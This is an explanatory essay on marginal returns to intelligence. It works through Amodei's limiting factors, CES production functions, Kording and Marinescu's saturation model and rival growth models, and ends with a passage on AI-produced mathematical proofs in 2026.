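# Marginal returns to intelligence and what else limits AI-driven progress

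## Amodei's argument and the economic terms it uses

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra output that a little more intelligence brings while every other input stays the same. It matters to the debate about how much, and how soon, very capable artificial intelligence would speed up science, technology and economic growth. An AI system might outthink every living biologist and still have to wait weeks for a cell culture to grow. Shortages of data, legal requirements and the laws of physics could also slow it down, to a degree that differs from field to field.

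In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that people who think about AI apply the economic term "marginal returns" to intelligence. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and previously worked in biology and neuroscience. The essay sketches a world in which everything goes right with AI, and he describes its contents as guesses. Because his company sells AI, he has an obvious reason to rate the returns to intelligence highly, so his discussion of what intelligence cannot do quickly is the more interesting part of the essay.

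### Powerful AI and the two forecasts Amodei rejects

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction associations. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, so it can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It has all the interfaces available to a person working remotely (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet), so it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each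 absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's speed figure needed little forecasting, because AI systems in 2024 could already, as he notes, read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. He uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, covering reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, and he leaves aside the dispute over whether that is one thing. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he asks only what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived.

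A sceptic who accepts this definition for the sake of argument can no longer object that the AI is too stupid, or that it can only analyse data others have collected, since it also runs experiments. The sceptic can still question how much such an AI would achieve, and how fast.

Amodei thinks two answers are wrong. The first, often called the Singularity, is that superior intelligence would build on itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem within seconds or days. He replies that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for hardware to be built and biological experiments to run. The second is that real-world data or social factors already set the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this worry, though he doubts that either fully holds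 the view. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress.

The first reply is better than the second because hardly anyone disputes that cells take days to grow. The second assumes what the sceptic doubts, that a large group of brilliant people would drastically speed up the solution of a social problem. Amodei's confidence that he can think of examples will not persuade someone who has watched brilliant people fail to solve one.

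He concludes that the truth lies somewhere between the two and varies by task, and he takes his way of thinking about the variation from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots. If it has ten planes and five pilots, a sixth pilot puts another plane in the air. If it has ten of each, an eleventh pilot puts up nothing, however good a flyer he is, because the planes have run out. Amodei suggests treating intelligence as economists would treat the pilots, and asking of any piece of work: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" (The nearest economic research he knows of concerns general purpose technologies, such as electricity, and the investments that make them useful.)

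Amodei draws on the history of biology for signs that a field has high returns to intelligence. If the same few people repeatedly make the big discoveries, skill probably matters more than luck or lengthy search. If a discovery could have been made years earlier, no material input was missing. Biologists knew of the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took about another 25 years to realize they could repurpose it for gene editing. If the successful projects were small and scrappy, money was not the scarce input. Amodei takes all three signs as evidence of high returns to intelligence in biology, and therefore expects powerful AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

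These signs are useful but weaker than they look. A scientist who makes one great discovery afterwards gets the best students, the best equipment and the easiest funding, so later successes may reflect those inputs as much as skill. The CRISPR case is harder to explain this way.

### The five limiting factors

The first item on Amodei's list of factors that limit intelligence, or are needed alongside it, is the speed of the outside world. An experiment on cells or animals can go only as fast as their biology allows, no matter who designed it. Hardware, materials, existing software and conversations with people cause similar delays. These delays add up when each step must finish before the next can begin, which is called serial dependence. A thousand copies of an AI can run a thousand unrelated experiments at once, but they cannot start the second experiment in a chain until they have the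 result of the first. Amodei therefore says that developing a cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

His second factor is the need for data. Particle physicists have produced many ingenious theories but cannot choose between them, because accelerators supply so few relevant measurements. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with the same measurements, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

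Amodei uses the term "intrinsic complexity" for systems that are hard to predict however much one knows about them. His example is the three-body problem, the task of working out how three objects move under one another's gravity. Even a vastly more capable predictor could forecast such a chaotic system only slightly further ahead, because small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a starting measurement a thousand times more precise extends the useful forecast by about ten days, and another ten days requires a measurement a thousand times more precise again.

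The fourth factor, constraints from humans, covers laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. An AI that shares its makers' aims would not break the law or hurt people to get a result, so it would have to follow legal requirements on clinical trials and accept people's reluctance to change how they live. Amodei cites nuclear power, among other examples, as a technology that works but has had far less effect than it could have, because of regulation or fear he considers misplaced. Many people would dispute that the fear is misplaced, but the constraint exists whether or not it is justified.

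The last factor is physical laws, which he describes as a starker version of the first. For instance, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how much computation can fit in a given space.

### Limits that hold for a year and limits that hold for good

The words "on what timescale" in Amodei's question imply a second claim, that a limit fixed in the short run may loosen in the long run because intelligence can be applied to the limit itself. An AI that must wait for animal experiments might develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. One that lacks data might help build the instrument that collects them. One that faces slow clinical trials might help improve the trial system, or improve the science until trials can be smaller and cheaper. Amodei therefore expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less over time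 as AI finds ways around more of them. Most never disappear completely, and physical laws do not change. The key question for him is how fast this happens and in what order.

Amodei's essay is testable because it gives a window of five to ten years. Without a date, its claim would be nearly impossible to refute, since intelligence might still get round any limit that remains. Getting round a limit also usually takes the very things that are in short supply, a difficulty he does not discuss at length. A bigger accelerator needs tunnels, magnets, money and planning permission, and a new cell-based test needs years of comparison with the animal experiments it is meant to replace.

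Cowen responded to the essay in a short post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, titled *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*. He quotes the passage about planes and pilots and agrees with much of the essay, but he expects slower progress because he sees human imperfections and present institutions and laws as more binding than Amodei does. He offers no estimate. Two people can accept the whole framework and still make quite different forecasts, because it identifies which quantities matter but doesn't specify how large they are.

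Amodei's confidence varies in the same way. He is most confident about inventing new technology, where he thinks the returns to intelligence are clearly high. He is less sure about economic growth in poor countries, which is limited by human constraints and a great deal of complexity. He describes 20 percent annual growth there as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to help peace and democracy by default, because it can make both sides of a conflict cleverer. This last case fits awkwardly with his list, because the obstacle is the opponent's own gain in intelligence rather than a shortage of some other factor.

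### Complements, substitutes and the elasticity between them

Economists have exact terms for the ideas in the air force example. A factor of production is anything a process needs to produce its output, such as labour, land or capital (machines and buildings). The marginal return to a factor is the extra output from adding a little more of it while holding the others fixed. Two factors are complements when each is of little use without the other, as with planes and pilots. They are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, as with oil and gas in a power station that burns both. A bottleneck is the scarce factor that currently limits output, so adding more of the others helps little.

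Two factors of production can change from complements to substitutes. Amodei gives farming as an example in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of powerful AI. Better ploughs and the first threshing machines did part of the farmer's work and made him more productive at the rest. Even when machines do 90 percent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. Later, combine harvesters and tractors replaced farmers in almost all of the work, and farm employment collapsed.

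Inputs can fall anywhere between perfect complements and perfect substitutes, and economists measure their position with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If intelligence becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to laboratory time, a firm that minimizes the cost of producing a given output will use about σ percent more intelligence for each hour in the laboratory. When σ is zero, the firm does not change its mix, because it needs the inputs in a fixed ratio, such as one pilot to one plane. When σ is very large, it switches almost entirely to whichever input is cheaper. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

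To get from σ to output, economists often use the CES production function. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution, which means that σ is the same however much of each input there is. With two inputs it reads

Y = [a · I^ρ + (1 − a) · X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, I is intelligence, X is the other input, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much intelligence counts. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches Y = I^a · X^(1 − a), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function.

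This example gives the two inputs equal weight, holds the other input at 1, and raises intelligence (I) from 1 to 10 to 100. The formula reduces to 2I/(1 + I) when σ is 0.5, √I when σ is 1, and ((1 + √I)/2)² when σ is 2.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output at I = 1 | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 100 | Ceiling as I grows without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
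| 1 (borderline) | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

As an example of the top row, a project might need one week of thinking and then one week of waiting for an experiment. If the thinking goes ten times faster, the project takes 1.1 weeks instead of 2, which is 1.82 times as fast. If the thinking goes a hundred times faster, the project takes 1.01 weeks, which is 1.98 times as fast. Even if the thinking were instant, the week of waiting would remain, so the project can never go more than twice as fast. The part of a job that does not speed up limits the speed of the whole, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

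Marginal returns to intelligence fall in all three rows. At the start, a small addition to intelligence raises output by half as much in every row. When intelligence reaches 100, the same addition raises output by 0.0002 times its size if σ is 0.5, 0.05 times if σ is 1, and 0.275 times if σ is 2. Output has a ceiling only when σ is 0.5. When σ is 1, output grows without limit, though ever more slowly. When σ is 2, the marginal return falls towards 0.25 but never below it, so 100 more units of intelligence always add at least 25 units of output.

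Amodei's 2024 essay refers to "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". That phrase alone fits every row of the table, including the one in which output rises thirtyfold, so showing that returns diminish doesn't show that progress will stall. His remark that a cancer cure may take some minimum time that can't be shortened is a much stronger claim, and it corresponds to the top row.

How much a ceiling matters depends on its height. In the top row the ceiling is 2 because the two inputs have equal weight. If intelligence instead has a weight of 0.9, as in a project with nine weeks of thinking and one of waiting, the ceiling rises to 10. It also rises steeply as σ approaches one. With equal weights and a σ of 0.9, the ceiling is 512, and output at an intelligence of 100 is about 7.5, compared with 10 in the borderline case. A ceiling that high would matter little in practice. How much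 another input limits progress therefore depends on how strongly it complements intelligence and how large a share of the work it does, not only on whether the two are complements.

Comparing the gains from adding each input shows whether one is a bottleneck. Suppose intelligence starts at 100. When σ is 0.5, doubling intelligence raises output only from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling the other input raises it to 3.92. When σ is 2, doubling intelligence raises output from 30.25 to about 57, while doubling the other input raises it only to about 33. Even then, adding more of the other input slightly raises the marginal return to intelligence. In that looser sense it is still a complementary factor, although the two inputs are substitutes by the σ convention.

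The formula can also represent ways around a limit. In the top row the ceiling is always twice the other input, so an AI that helps build a bigger accelerator and doubles the data also doubles the ceiling. A reliable computer simulation that replaces an animal experiment instead raises the weight on intelligence, or makes intelligence easier to substitute for the other input, because work that required waiting now requires thinking. In Amodei's long run, such changes keep happening. The table shows only the short run because it fixes the other input at 1.

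The formula has no unit for intelligence. Ten times the speed or ten times as many copies is easy to count, but nobody knows what it would mean for a physicist to be ten times as intelligent. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, combines all three kinds of increase.

### What Amodei has said since

Amodei keeps the argument in his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, but he gives less weight to delay. He repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI and still expects a gap between its arrival and its effects. In 2025 he had predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In a footnote he reconciles this with his view that AI more capable than everyone may be only one or two years away, explaining that many of the consequences may take a few years longer than the technology. However, he writes that the slow spread of AI through the economy will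 "merely buy us time", since start-ups will either help established firms adopt it or put them out of business.

Amodei also now recalls his 2024 essay as suggesting that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible, but in the essay he called 20 percent a dream for the developing world and warned that it would not happen by default. In a 2024 footnote, he expected AI that builds better AI to matter less than people imagine. He now says that this feedback loop has started and may be one or two years from running without humans.

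He gave the fullest restatement in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, published in February 2026. Amodei again describes the two extremes and places between them a world that is "extremely fast, but not instant". He describes two steep curves, one for what the models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. The second curve lags because large firms have to get a new tool through legal and security review, change permissions, rewrite old software and explain the expense to managers two levels down. They adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months after start-ups do, although it is just as easy for their programmers to install.

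Patel called diffusion an excuse that people use when a model cannot do the job. He argued that if models really were as good as employees, companies would take them on more easily than they hire people, because an AI can read a company's entire message archive in minutes and share what it learns with every other copy. Companies hire people constantly, even though people are slower to train and harder to vet. Amodei answered that adoption lags even for products that clearly work, though he granted that AI will spread faster than any earlier technology. Patel's objection is a serious one for the whole framework because a shortage of intelligence and a shortage of some other factor can look the same from the outside. In both cases, the AI is available but the work is not getting done.

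Amodei does plan his spending as though the lag were real. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if a country of geniuses was so close. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure when the revenue would follow. It might take one or two years, or possibly as many as five. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year, a trend that would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If he bought computing power on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) focused on this risk in its report on the interview.

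He also raised a kind of diminishing return that the 2024 essay had not stressed. Models can keep getting smarter, he told Patel, but there is a question of "diminishing returns on their value in the world", because once AI has solved human biology, harder, more abstruse mathematics may matter little to anyone. Returns diminish in this case because people have less use for the next thing the AI produces, not because a scarce input limits how much it can produce.

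In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei treats human constraints as something for governments to remove. He warns that AI will produce more new drugs than regulators can handle, since they typically take seven to eight years over a candidate, and he asks them to set standards now for accepting simulations in place of some experiments. In 2024 he had imagined intelligence helping to find ways around such rules, but here he wants legislators and agencies to start without waiting for it. He also writes of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world", by which he means the danger that a government or company with powerful AI could seize control by surprise, gaining at everyone else's expense.

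Amodei's claims about what AI has achieved so far remain modest. In August 2026 he conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he repeated the hope of a century of scientific and medical progress in a decade, but added that "experiments and clinical trials will still take time", according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026).

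On the day of the listing, Amodei described a limit that the 2024 list does not mention. He told CNBC that AI that helps to build AI is like a machine that lets someone who used to drive at 60 miles an hour drive at 200. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic would rather drive at 90 and use the surplus to build the model in the right way. This could also count as a constraint from humans, though the humans in the 2024 essay were regulators, voters and patients who stood between a finished technology and its use, whereas here the developers are holding back the intelligence itself.

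## A formal model in which the returns to intelligence level off

The ceiling of 2 in the σ = 0.5 example followed from numbers picked for convenience. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu, both at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a reason to expect such a ceiling in a real economy. In an article for general readers, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they imagine a baseball batter with an infinitely smart brain. He still misses some balls, because they pass out of his reach or move too fast for any human arm. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation" and think it applies across the economy.

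### Physical work and intelligence work

Kording and Marinescu divide production into two sectors. The physical sector does the work that needs a body or a machine in a particular place, and the intelligence sector does the information processing that people could do remotely. Surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching therefore count as physical, however much thought they take. Each sector combines workers with capital, which is machinery and buildings in the physical sector and AI in the intelligence sector. AI replaces intelligence workers easily, while machines replace physical workers only with difficulty. Workers who lose intelligence jobs can move into physical ones.

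Intelligence work and physical work are hard to separate in official statistics. For their baseline, Kording and Marinescu count as physical workers the 30 percent of American workers whose jobs require them to use their feet or legs. They note that a similar share, 34 percent, do not use a keyboard. But the keyboard test would count a surgeon who types up her notes as an intelligence worker, which contradicts the definition.

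Kording and Marinescu expect AI to outgrow everything else because it already does. The price of having AI do a given task, such as generating text, halves about every six months. American capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, and the population grows by less than 1 percent a year. Robots have become cheaper too, but their price is now falling much more slowly. They conclude that the other inputs are "essentially stationary" next to AI. That is a fair approximation over two or three years but a less reliable one over longer periods, since capital input growing by 3.4 percent a year doubles in 21 years.

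### How high the ceiling is

The outputs of the two sectors, P for physical and I for intelligence, combine through the CES function:

Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1 − τ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ (tau) is the weight on the physical sector, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before. If the sectors are complements, σ is below one and ρ is negative. A negative power of a very large number is close to zero, so the term (1 − τ) · I^ρ vanishes as I grows. That leaves

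Y → [τ · P^ρ]^(1/ρ) = τ^(1/ρ) · P

If P is fixed, this is a constant. The marginal return to intelligence is (1 − τ) · (Y/I)^(1/σ), which falls to zero because I keeps growing and Y does not.

The baseline has a σ of 0.6 and a τ of 0.2, which caps output at about 11.2P. Output equals P when I equals P, and rises to 4.4P when I is 10P, 8.7P when I is 100P, and 10.5P when I is 1,000P.

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how easily intelligence replaces physical work across an economy. They borrow the 0.6 from Oberfield and Raval's 2021 study of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligence input. The resemblance is weak, because much factory labour is physical by Kording and Marinescu's definition. The estimate also reflects the fairly modest changes in wages and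 prices that factories have faced, whereas they apply it to a thousandfold increase in intelligence. They chose the value of τ without using data, to illustrate a case in which wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads.

The ceiling depends heavily on these choices. The table gives it, as a multiple of P, for the values Kording and Marinescu try in their simulations.

| Weight on the physical sector (τ) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.9 |
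|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 32 | 1 billion |
| 0.20 | 5 | 11.2 | 2 million |
| 0.35 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 12,700 |

When σ is 0.9 the ceiling exists only on paper, so their argument needs σ to be well below one.

Even with the baseline numbers, the formula gives a ceiling of about 18 times the output of the same economy without AI, although the economy gains no machines or workers. Part of the increase comes from people moving out of intelligence jobs, which more than doubles P. An economy growing 2 percent a year would take almost 150 years to grow as much. Kording and Marinescu foresee a "significant but ultimately bounded transformation", but "significant" understates an increase this large.

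The eighteenfold figure is probably too high. It implies that the physical sector earns only about a quarter of all income before AI arrives, but manual workers took 30 percent of earnings in 2023, and the owners of machines and buildings receive substantial income as well. We can calculate the ceiling without τ. With P fixed, it is s^(1/ρ) times present output, where s is the physical sector's present share of income. If s is one half and σ is 0.6, more intelligence can raise output to at most 2.8 times its present level.

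### Weak returns to compute are a separate matter

Returns can also fall inside the intelligence sector, before its output meets the physical sector at all. The gain from one more unit of AI capital, K_I, is a product of two terms:

∂Y/∂K_I = (∂Y/∂I) · (∂I/∂K_I)

Complementarity between the sectors shrinks ∂Y/∂I, the value of extra intelligence. The other term is the amount of intelligence that extra AI capital yields. Kording and Marinescu measure this capital as effective compute, which is processing power adjusted for software efficiency. Once AI does every intelligence task, they set I = K_I^θ, with θ (theta) at 0.94 in the baseline, so doubling effective compute raises intelligence by 92 percent. At the lowest θ they try, 0.6, the same doubling raises it by 52 percent.

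A θ below one cannot produce a ceiling by itself, because K_I^0.6 still grows without limit. Complementarity caps output even if every unit of compute yields a full unit of intelligence. A finding that AI models improve slowly as they get bigger is therefore evidence about θ but doesn't support the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu cite research on this slow improvement to justify a θ below one, but they take the value 0.94 from returns to scale in professional services, where the workers are people.

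### Evidence from within the human range

Kording and Marinescu also argue that returns to intelligence are already visibly falling, and their first example is IQ and earnings. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Ability and pay were strongly related overall. Above €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about 84 percent of people. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them in pay.

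The Swedish study measures how clever high earners are, whereas the ceiling concerns how much more a cleverer person produces. If luck or family connections put some mediocre men into the best-paid jobs, average ability at the top would flatten even if every extra point of ability raised a man's pay. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a response to the study, also disputes the finding. It reports that the relation gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at earnings by ability or at ability by earnings. Kording and Marinescu also cite Lewis Terman's study of children with IQs above 140, who did reasonably well but not uniformly so. Terman's team had tested and turned away two children who later won Nobel Prizes. That is a good reason to distrust IQ as a measure of scientific talent, but not to think that more talent would be useless. All of these studies were of humans,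 so they don't bear on minds far above the human range.

The evidence on research is more relevant. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that the number of researchers keeps rising while the growth each of them generates falls, in fields including computing, farming and medicine. This bears on Amodei's "country of geniuses", because a million copies of an AI resemble a million extra researchers, but it is weak evidence about one researcher who is far abler than any human. It also suggests a different mechanism. Ideas may be getting harder to find because people found the easy ones first. A fixed stock of physical equipment is an unlikely explanation, because laboratories and instruments were multiplying over the same period.

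Computers are the best of the four historical parallels because they surpassed humans at arithmetic and record-keeping long ago. At their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, information and communication technologies added no more than one percentage point to annual growth, though computing power was doubling about every two years. But computers could not decide what to calculate or what to do with the answer. Growth may have been limited by human thought rather than physical capacity, in which case an AI that supplied the thought would remove that limit.

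The last evidence comes from chatbot users. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time. In American surveys from August and November 2024, users reported saving 5.4 percent, or 1.4 percent averaged across the whole workforce. Experiments on particular tasks found gains of 15 to 56 percent. These figures are out of date because they describe early models that needed constant supervision. By August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). The figures also have no bearing on intelligence above the human range.

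The case for a ceiling therefore rests on the physical input, and on whether it stays fixed.

### If AI can build machines

The derivation does not let intelligence change P. This is reasonable in the short run because, as Körding and Marinescu point out, American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. They also accept that if physical capacity grows slowly, it causes slower growth rather than a plateau.

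Suppose that AI designs and orders more machines, but each machine still needs workers. In the model, the physical sector is itself a CES function of machines and labour, also with an elasticity of 0.6, so the limited supply of labour caps the sector's output even if the supply of machines is unlimited. With the baseline weights, the ceiling rises about fivefold but does not go away.

The ceiling on output disappears if robots can replace human physical labor. P is then proportional to the stock of machines, K. When intelligence is abundant, output is too, so Y = cK for some constant c. If the economy invests a fraction v of its output in new machines each year, and a fraction δ of the old ones wears out, the stock grows at the rate v · c − δ. As long as that rate is positive, output grows exponentially. The marginal return to intelligence is still almost zero, because machines are the bottleneck.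 Returns to intelligence can therefore saturate, in Kording and Marinescu's sense, while output grows without limit.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach this result with nearly the same formula. They treat physical capital, including robots and computer chips, as a complement to the thinking done by people and AI, and they let saving increase the capital stock. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, growth probably accelerates, the owners of physical capital end up with almost all income, and the share going to AI software falls towards zero. If people must still do some essential part of the thinking, they become the bottleneck instead. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a related model, that part includes high-level political, military and managerial decisions, so the most explosive growth requires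 people to give up control.

Kording and Marinescu answer the objection about robots by renaming the sectors, so that the "human domain" contains whatever machines cannot profitably do and the "machine domain" contains the rest. The algebra stays the same, but the limit now depends on some essential work staying with people, rather than on cars needing steel and meals needing cooking. They expect this because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so.

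Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, disagrees about the expense. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. He used 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machinery. Physical output could double about once a year without new technology, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half of output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months. He expects the first doubling of the economy's overall production to take several years, because few such robots exist and the machine tools to make them are scarce.

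Binder's estimate depends on construction times much shorter than today's average. *The AI industrial explosion*, the technical account of his method, suggests that robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months, and cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 168 days. The calculation also assumes an AI that can operate any machine a person can. It is useful for estimating how fast output could rise if the ceiling were removed, but it cannot show that this will happen.

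How long physical work remains unautomated could matter more than whether it remains so forever. In an illustration in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The illustration assumes that computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, which amounts to a ten-million-fold increase over the 80 years in between. At one doubling every six months, the pace Growiec and colleagues cite for leading AI models, the same increase would take less than twelve years.

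*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a σ of one rather than a lower value. It combines cognitive and physical inputs to research in the Cobb–Douglas form, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the physical inputs stay fixed, technology can still reach any level in this model, but cognitive effort must grow about 43 percent faster to keep up the same pace of progress.

### A rival model in which the questions run out

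*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models Amodei's country of geniuses without physical inputs. Questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. A routine worker guesses from the known answer, and the guess is worth 1 − d/q, where d is the distance from the middle and q is the distance beyond which a guess is not worth acting on. A genius works out the exact answer, but the effort grows with distance, so the net value is 1 − η · d², where a higher η (eta) means more effort at a given distance. AI geniuses follow the same formula, with an η at least as high as the human one, and their supply is unlimited.

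The return to intelligence in this model depends on how far a question is from the known answer. Close to that answer, a genius adds almost nothing to what a routine worker achieves. If q is 0.25 and η is 2, a genius adds the most, 0.875, just where routine workers have to give up, compared with 0.5 at the far ends of the line. A manager with few geniuses should therefore send them to the edge of existing knowledge rather than to the most remote questions. When AI geniuses become plentiful, they take over the questions near the edge, and human geniuses move to the most remote ones.

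In the model, more geniuses and better geniuses also have separate effects. With the same q, routine workers alone produce a total value of 0.25. Unlimited AI geniuses with an η of 3 triple that to 0.75, and making them perfect would raise it by only another third, to 1. Beyond that point, extra intelligence adds no value, however many machines there are, because every question already has a perfect answer.

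This limit is built into the model, as the fixed P is in Kording and Marinescu's. Agrawal and his co-authors fix the range of questions in advance and treat each genius's answer as "ephemeral", so it never becomes a second known point from which others can work. In actual research, people build on one another's answers, and a good answer usually raises new questions.

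## Mathematics: progress where almost nothing but reasoning is needed

Agrawal and his co-authors left physical inputs out of their model, and in practice mathematics needs almost none. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, take new measurements or get regulatory approval. Of the five factors on Amodei's list, only physical law plainly applies, because computing takes chips and energy. If extra intelligence brings large gains in any field, it should do so in mathematics.

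### The results of 2026

In mid-2025 AI's best-known achievement in mathematics was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later, AI systems were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had made ten advances, including solutions to three problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). On 6 October the company published 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers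 are spaced.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put the wave in historical proportion by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is not the same as how hard it is, and the method probably favours problems with a distinctive name and a large field around them.

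AI's mathematical results go well beyond counterexamples, which a machine might find by long search without much insight, and one of which is enough to refute a general claim. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent.

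Some of the proofs also used an idea in place of a search. The chromatic number of the plane is the smallest number of colours that can cover a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours are too few. OpenAI's model has since ruled out five as well, by proving that any colouring with five colours would imply a better-behaved one, and that no such better-behaved colouring exists. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch admits in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) that he had assumed the model had found a bigger network.

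Amodei treats a discovery that people could have made years earlier as a sign that only intelligence was missing, and several of these results fit that description. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used one of his favourite techniques. The technique had already been published, but nobody had thought to use it on these problems.

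On 23 November, the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture from the 1970s holds that the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the determinant, a similar-looking formula. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the two proofs used similar techniques. The close timing suggests that when the problem was solved depended more on the models' ability than on luck, although the second company may have held its proof back until the first one published.

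### Who had the ideas and who checked them

On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length or cost that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that joins a group of towns. An algorithm runs in linear time if doubling the size of the network roughly doubles the work. A linear-time algorithm that relied on random choices already existed. The best deterministic algorithm, meaning one without random choices, missed linear time by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below five for any network that could physically exist. Closing this gap took decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

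Khanna and his co-authors credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

Computers did much more of the checking for the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic settled on 2 December. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller flat piece of the space that the rule maps into itself. A rotation of ordinary space maps its own axis to itself. Hilbert spaces have lengths and angles, as ordinary space does, but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the origin. A bounded operator stretches lengths by no more than some fixed factor, and a closed subspace includes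 every point its members approach. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without such a subspace, but only in spaces that need not have angles. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville separately argued that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes.

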